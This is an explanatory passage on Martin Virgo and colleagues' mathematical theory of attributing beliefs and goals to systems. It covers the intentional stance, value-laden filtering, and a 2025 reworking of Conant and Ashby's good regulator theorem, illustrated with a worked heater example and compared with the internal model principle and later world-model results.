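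*Unifilar Machines and the Adjoint Structure of Bayesian Filtering* (Virgo, 2023) restates the theory of beliefs in category theory. A unifilar machine produces random outputs, but its input and output together determine its next state. Virgo showed how to turn a model of a hidden process into an ideal filter, a unifilar machine whose states are probability distributions over the hidden states. He proved that the structure-preserving maps from any unifilar machine to the hidden process correspond one to one with those from the machine to the ideal filter, a kind of correspondence called an adjunction. An interpretation map is a structure-preserving map from a machine to the hidden process, so a machine with a consistent interpretation simulates the ideal filter. The Kalman filter, a standard tool in control engineering, is one such machine, and it stores only the mean and spread of a bell-shaped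 distribution.

### Attributing goals from behaviour alone

In *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo asked which beliefs and goals an observer could attribute to a system from its behaviour alone, since an observer often can't see inside it. They gave the proofs in *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025).

They describe behaviour with what they call a transducer, which gives a probability for each possible output. After producing an output and receiving an input, it becomes another transducer. A technique called coinduction makes this definition rigorous, although it seems circular. Ordinary induction builds objects up from a starting point, as when we build the whole numbers by starting at zero and repeatedly adding one. Coinduction instead defines an object by what it does now and what remains afterwards. An infinite list, for example, is a first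 item followed by another infinite list. To prove that two such lists are the same, one shows that their first items match and that the same argument applies to the rest.

The attributed beliefs and goal take the form of a "teleo-environment", a second transducer that receives the system's actions and outputs sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system can't detect. A system's behaviour is optimal if it maximises the probability of at least one success. An observer may attribute any teleo-environment for which the behaviour is optimal, even one that looks nothing like the system's real surroundings.

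One of their main results is that a system that is optimal for a teleo-environment now will be optimal, after the next step, for an updated version of that teleo-environment. The update uses Bayes' rule to condition on the action, the sensor reading and, less obviously, the assumption that success has not yet happened. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering". Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of succeeding at once and entering situation X, and otherwise enters situation Y. It can't tell which situation it is in. Action A would bring another success in X, and action B would bring a first success in Y. The agent should choose B even though it is probably in X, because in X it has already achieved its goal. An observer can restore ordinary Bayesian updating by attributing a slightly different teleo-environment, in which success can happen only once.

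McGregor and colleagues also show that a system's behaviour is the unique best response to some teleo-environment exactly when that behaviour is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, they construct an environment that offers a 3/4 chance of success at every step, but no further chances after the first deviation. A system that never deviates is certain to succeed in the long run, while any other behaviour risks failure. Random behaviour can't be the unique best response, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do equally well.

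By this standard even a rock is an agent, since staying still is the unique best response to an environment that penalises any movement. McGregor and colleagues see the result as a challenge to attempts to tell agents from non-agents by their behaviour. It also shows that attributing a goal to a system may tell us little about it when the observer can also choose the environment. Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, who infer an agent's goal from its behaviour, usually take the environment as known.

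The results change if the system has limited abilities. In a version of the "absent-minded driver" problem, a driver must leave a motorway at the second exit but has no memory of passing the first. If the driver continues at each exit with probability $p$, the chance of success is $p(1-p)$, which is highest at $p=1/2$. The unique best policy for a driver without memory is therefore random, with a 25% chance of success. Value-laden filtering also fails here. Once the driver has passed the first exit, the best action in the updated problem is to leave immediately, but the driver's policy is still to toss a coin.

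McGregor and colleagues consider it a strength that one system can have many attributions, because taking the intentional stance is optional and so is the way an observer applies it. However, they acknowledge that their theory can't yet identify the better attributions. For example, it would rarely help to explain an animal's behaviour by saying that it believes any other behaviour would be disastrous. Dennett also thought that the intentional stance was much more useful for some systems than for others, and the theory doesn't capture this difference. McGregor and colleagues suspect that considering limits on memory and computation may solve these problems.

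### Links to AI research

The two papers on the intentional stance are linked through some of their funding to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems), an organisation that supports AI safety research, gave the papers financial and technical support. McGregor also had a scholarship grant from the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group at Charles University in Prague. The Templeton grant funded Virgo's own work on the papers. GoodAI, an AI company, gave additional support to the 2022 paper with Biehl.

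In their summary for ELSI, Virgo and Biehl said that the Templeton project would help "to build better artificial agents" and contribute to the foundations of machine learning. With McGregor and timorl, Virgo compared current disputes over whether large language models are agents to older ones about thermostats. They argued that it is worth explaining how even a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent, and took no side on what a "true" agent is. Virgo makes no broader statement about AI or its risks in these papers.

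## The 2025 theorem on regulators and models

Virgo's 2025 theorem connects the theory of interpretation maps with an older idea from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. The theory uses how a system changes to work out which beliefs fit it. The older idea is that a system that controls something well must have some kind of model of it.

### Conant and Ashby's claim

Engineers often build a model of the thing they want to control, such as the air traffic around an airport, but in 1970 they generally regarded this step as optional. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) set out to prove that it was necessary. They thought the result would also give brain science a theoretical basis, because the brain acts as a regulator for its owner's survival and so would have to model its environment.

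In their set-up, an event in the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy here measures unpredictability and is zero if the outcome is always the same.

Suppose a regulator sometimes responds to the same event in two ways that lead to different outcomes. It could then reduce the entropy of the outcomes by favouring whichever is already more common. If the two outcomes occurred 60% and 40% of the time, for instance, a shift to 70% and 30% would cut the entropy from about 0.97 bits to 0.88. An optimal regulator leaves no room for such improvement, so it must produce a single outcome for each event. It may still have several responses that lead to that outcome, but only one is needed. If it uses only one, its response is a fixed function of the event, and Conant and Ashby count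 such a regulator as a model of the system.

The proof therefore covers only the simplest optimal regulators, not every good one. Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators could do equally well without being models, and called those regulators "unnecessarily complex". In later blog posts, John Baez and John Wentworth pointed out the gap between the title and the theorem. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), Wentworth added that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system's state.

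The definition of a model is also very weak. A regulator that merely copies the system's state would qualify. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that a regulator that always does the same thing would also qualify, because a constant is a function. Conant and Ashby had seen the danger, remarking that with so many definitions of similarity available, one could seemingly "make practically any assertion one likes" and then adjust the definitions until it was true.

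Wentworth's repair gives the regulator a memory. The regulator receives some information early and must store what it needs until a later signal determines which of many tasks it faces. If it must store as little as possible while still choosing optimally, and the tasks are varied enough, its memory is equivalent to a posterior over the system's states. The regulator then contains a real model, but only under those conditions.

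A different kind of objection to Conant and Ashby's claim came from artificial life. Valentino Braitenberg described simple vehicles that can steer towards a lamp with little more than wires from their light sensors to their motors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a robot could act intelligently by responding to it directly. Such systems succeed at their tasks with no evident model, which seemed to refute the claim. Yet *From Maps to Metabolism*, a critique of computational theories of mind from November 2026, still treats it as established, describing even a thermostat as containing a model of room temperature.

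### Good sets and regulating sets

Virgo took up the problem with Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci, and they published their theorem in the proceedings of the October 2025 Artificial Life Conference. They kept the idea that every good regulator has a model but changed what "having a model" means.

They begin with an agent coupled to an environment. The agent has a state $x$ and the environment a state $y$. At each time step, the agent takes an action $r(x)$ that depends only on its state. The environment then moves to a new state $y'$ and produces a sensor reading $s$, and the agent moves to the state $u(x,s)$. The pair as a whole therefore follows the rule

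$$(x,y)\rightarrow(u(x,s),\,y').$$

The agent receives only the reading, which may reveal little about the environment.

An observer next chooses a good set $G$, which contains every acceptable combination of agent state and environment state. For a thermostat, $G$ might include every combination in which the room is at a comfortable temperature. For an animal, membership in $G$ might depend only on the animal's own body temperature. The definition covers both cases because each element of $G$ specifies both the agent's state and the environment's.

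Whether the pair stays in $G$ can depend on where it starts. Virgo and colleagues therefore look for a regulating set $R$, which must contain at least one combination, lie inside $G$, and be impossible for the pair to leave. If such a set exists, the agent is a good regulator. The definition doesn't require the agent to do as well as possible or to recover from every starting point.

A simple heater shows how this works. The example is made up for illustration and does not come from the paper. A heater that is on raises the temperature by 1 degree per step, and one that is off lowers it by 1. The sensor then reads high if the new temperature is 21 or above, which switches the heater off. Otherwise it reads low, which switches the heater on. The good set is every combination with a temperature from 19 to 22 degrees, which gives eight combinations:

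| Heater now | Temperature now | New temperature | Reading | Heater next |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| On | 19 | 20 | Low | On |
| On | 20 | 21 | High | Off |
| On | 21 | 22 | High | Off |
| On | 22 | 23 | High | Off |
| Off | 19 | 18 | Low | On |
| Off | 20 | 19 | Low | On |
| Off | 21 | 20 | Low | On |
| Off | 22 | 21 | High | Off |

Two combinations fail immediately, because (on, 22) leads to 23 degrees and (off, 19) leads to 18. None of the other six leads to either of these or out of the good set, so together they form the largest regulating set. There are also smaller regulating sets, such as the pair (on, 20) and (off, 21), each of which leads to the other.

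### From regulating sets to beliefs

In the 2025 theorem, a belief is the set of environment states that the agent considers possible, whereas the 2021 theory described beliefs with probabilities. A set with one member represents certainty, a set containing every state represents complete ignorance, and an empty set represents contradictory beliefs, which no state could satisfy.

Updating such a belief is a matter of elimination. Suppose someone knows that the environment is in one of the states in a set $B$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reading $s$. They can work out what each state in $B$ would lead to and discard every result that would have produced a different reading. What remains is

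$$\mathrm{update}(B,a,s)=\{y' : \text{some } y\in B \text{ leads to } y' \text{ and } s \text{ under action } a\}.$$

Virgo and colleagues also allow the person to forget. The new belief must include everything in the updated set, but it may include other states as well. If $\psi(x)$ is the belief that the observer attributes to agent state $x$, consistency therefore requires

$$\mathrm{update}(\psi(x),r(x),s)\subseteq\psi(u(x,s))$$

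for every agent state and every reading. As in the 2021 theory, any new belief is allowed after a reading that the old one ruled out.

Because the agent is allowed to forget, consistency alone is easy to achieve. An agent that always believes anything is possible is consistent whatever it does. The observer must therefore also attribute a goal to the agent, given by a set $\phi(x)$ of acceptable environment states for each agent state $x$. The agent is a good regulator from its own point of view if every state in $\psi(x)$ is also in $\phi(x)$, so that its belief implies that it is meeting its goal. At least one agent state must also have a nonempty belief, since an empty belief passes this test automatically.

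The theorem is that the two definitions of a good regulator are equivalent. To get from the first to the second, the observer takes $\psi(x)$ to be all the environment states that $R$ pairs with $x$, and $\phi(x)$ to be all those that $G$ pairs with $x$. The agent then regulates successfully with this $G$ and $R$ exactly when it has consistent beliefs that guarantee its goal.

The proof matches the requirements one by one. $R$ is non-empty exactly when some agent state has a non-empty belief, and $R$ lies inside $G$ exactly when every belief lies inside the corresponding goal. The remaining requirement is that the pair can't leave $R$, which means that if $y$ is in $\psi(x)$, the next environment state must be in the belief attached to the agent's next state. Collecting all the values of $y$ that produce the same reading turns this into the consistency condition.

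In the heater example, the largest regulating set attributes the belief {19, 20, 21} to "on" and {20, 21, 22} to "off". When the heater is on, the three possible temperatures rise to 20, 21 and 22. If the sensor reads high, only 21 and 22 remain possible. The heater switches off, and its new belief, {20, 21, 22}, includes both of them, but also 20, which the reading had just ruled out. The heater loses that information because it has only two states and can't store the more precise belief. If the sensor reads low instead, only 20 remains possible, and the heater stays on with the belief {19, 20, 21}.

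The regulating set made up of (on, 20) and (off, 21) gives the same heater different beliefs. "On" now means being certain that the temperature is 20, and "off" means being certain that it is 21. If the heater starts at (on, 19), its belief that the temperature is 20 is false and rules out the low reading that comes next. A belief attributed through a regulating set is guaranteed to be true only if the pair starts inside that set.

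Because the model always concerns the environment, an animal that regulates only its own body can still be interpreted as having beliefs about its surroundings. Virgo and colleagues suggest a link to enactivism, an approach to cognition in which meaning arises from an organism's need to maintain itself.

### Doorstops and detectives

A doorstop keeps a door open, so it can be a good regulator by this definition, and the theorem then attributes a model to it. This looks absurd, since a doorstop has only one state.

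Virgo and colleagues raise this objection themselves and accept the result. The belief attributed to the doorstop is that the environment is somewhere in $R$. Since the pair can't leave $R$, that belief stays correct at the next step, and the doorstop never has to revise it. The model may describe a complicated environment, but it is trivial in that the belief doesn't depend on the doorstop's state. An observer can use this interpretation but has little reason to take it seriously.

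Their contrasting example is a detective who looks for clues, questions witnesses and rules out suspects. The detective's state and the belief attributed to it change with each discovery. Virgo and colleagues describe the detective as highly "intertwined" with the environment, because success depends on feedback between the two. Braitenberg's vehicles fall in between, since they react to their surroundings but also rely on their bodies and the world to produce much of their behaviour.

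This removes the conflict with artificial life, because a robot without an evident model no longer counts against the theorem. But the theorem also no longer reveals much about how any particular robot works, and it doesn't support Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should begin by building a model. It would be more informative to know how far a system's beliefs depend on its state, but Virgo and colleagues don't yet have a way to measure this.

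### The observer's choices

An observer must make three choices before applying the theorem:

- which system to treat as the agent, and where to draw its boundary;
- what the agent is trying to do, which determines $G$;
- how it manages to do it, which determines $R$.

For the heater, an observer could count the sensor as part of the room or part of the heater, choose a wider temperature range, or use either of the two regulating sets. As in the 2021 theory, a designer's intentions or an organism's evolutionary history may favour some choices over others. An observer could also make it a rule to choose the largest regulating set as $R$, but a smaller one may be much easier to find and check.

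Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to remove the observer, but don't develop them. One is to study every possible boundary, goal and regulating set at once, a task they think category theory would suit well. Another is to rank the choices by a numerical score. Biology might also favour particular choices. In autopoiesis and enactivism, self-maintenance matters more than other goals, so $G$ could consist of all the states in which the system still exists. That would settle the goal without appealing to anyone's preferences, but it requires a precise account of when a living system has ceased to exist.

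### The internal model principle

Control theorists had already developed the internal model principle, which is related to Conant and Ashby's claim but more rigorous. Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues examined its assumptions in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), seven months before the regulator theorem appeared in the conference proceedings.

Their version has a controller, a "plant" that it controls, and an environment that disturbs the plant. The first assumption is this arrangement, in which the controller can observe the plant's full state and nothing affects the environment. The second is that the whole system eventually reaches its target states and stays there, wherever it starts. The third is that once the system is on target, the controller stops responding to the plant and runs through its own sequence of states. Under these assumptions, the controller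 is a simplified copy of the entire system, including itself. To show that it models the environment in particular, control theorists add a fourth assumption, that once the system has settled, each environment state occurs with exactly one state of the whole system.

Baltieri and colleagues find this fourth assumption hard to justify. They also consider the third one strong. For example, if noise keeps pushing a system around within an acceptable range, the controller must go on reacting to keep it there.

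They then show that any controller that is a model in the control theorist's sense also has a model in Virgo's sense, a consistent set of beliefs. Suppose four disturbances repeat in a fixed order while the controller alternates between states A and B, with A always coinciding with the first or third disturbance. An observer can then read A as the belief that the first or third disturbance is occurring, and B as the belief that the second or fourth is.

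The resulting beliefs are unusually simple, however. They change over time, but not in response to observations, and no two of them overlap. With the heater's largest regulating set, the beliefs do respond to observations, because the reading determines whether "on" leads to "on" or "off". They also overlap, because both include 20 and 21 degrees.

The regulator theorem drops the last three assumptions and the requirement that the controller observe everything. It requires only one starting point from which regulation succeeds, and it allows the agent to keep reacting to its sensors indefinitely. The tradeoff is that it does not establish that the controller resembles what it controls.

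### Limits and related results

The theorem applies only to deterministic systems that change in discrete steps. Virgo and colleagues expect that they could easily extend it to systems with several possible next states, if no probabilities are attached to those states. How to include probabilities is less obvious, because a regulating set must be impossible to leave, whereas a real heater might fail on one cold night in a thousand and still be good.

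*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) measures how much of a model a regulator contains, rather than whether it contains one. Ruffini compares the length of the shortest computer program that can reproduce the world's output with the regulator on and with it off. If the regulator makes the output much simpler, the regulator and the world are unlikely to have little information in common. By this standard, an ordinary on/off thermostat contains a highly compressed model of its room, although it lacks the internal model that control theorists require for exact regulation. The length of the shortest program can't be computed, so researchers would have to estimate it with compression software. Ruffini's quantity also measures only shared information, so it doesn't directly distinguish a regulator whose beliefs change with observations from one whose beliefs don't.

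Virgo and colleagues think their theorem could provide a basis for research on extracting models from trained AI agents, and cite Richens's work as an example. Richens and colleagues study agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of smaller goals. They prove that one can recover the probabilities of transitions in the environment from how such an agent acts. For a transition with a 50% chance, the error is at most 10 percentage points if the agent is optimal for sequences of up to 51 smaller goals. An agent that pursues only immediate results need not contain a model of its environment's transitions.

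This conclusion is stronger than Virgo's, because the recovered model must be close to the truth and doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation. It also needs much stronger assumptions. The agent must be competent at many tasks, whereas the heater has only one, and the 2025 proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, extends the result to environments that the agent can observe only partly.

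A system can be interpreted as having a model without containing one, a distinction that is easy to overlook. In *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers*, Zhuravlev (2026) applies Virgo's theorem to a speculative theory of physics in which space and time emerge from a changing network. He first concludes that persistent structures in the network "can be interpreted as maintaining internal models", but then treats them as systems that must have such models and learn by adjusting their parameters. The theorem doesn't justify that step, since the attributed model could be as trivial as the doorstop's.
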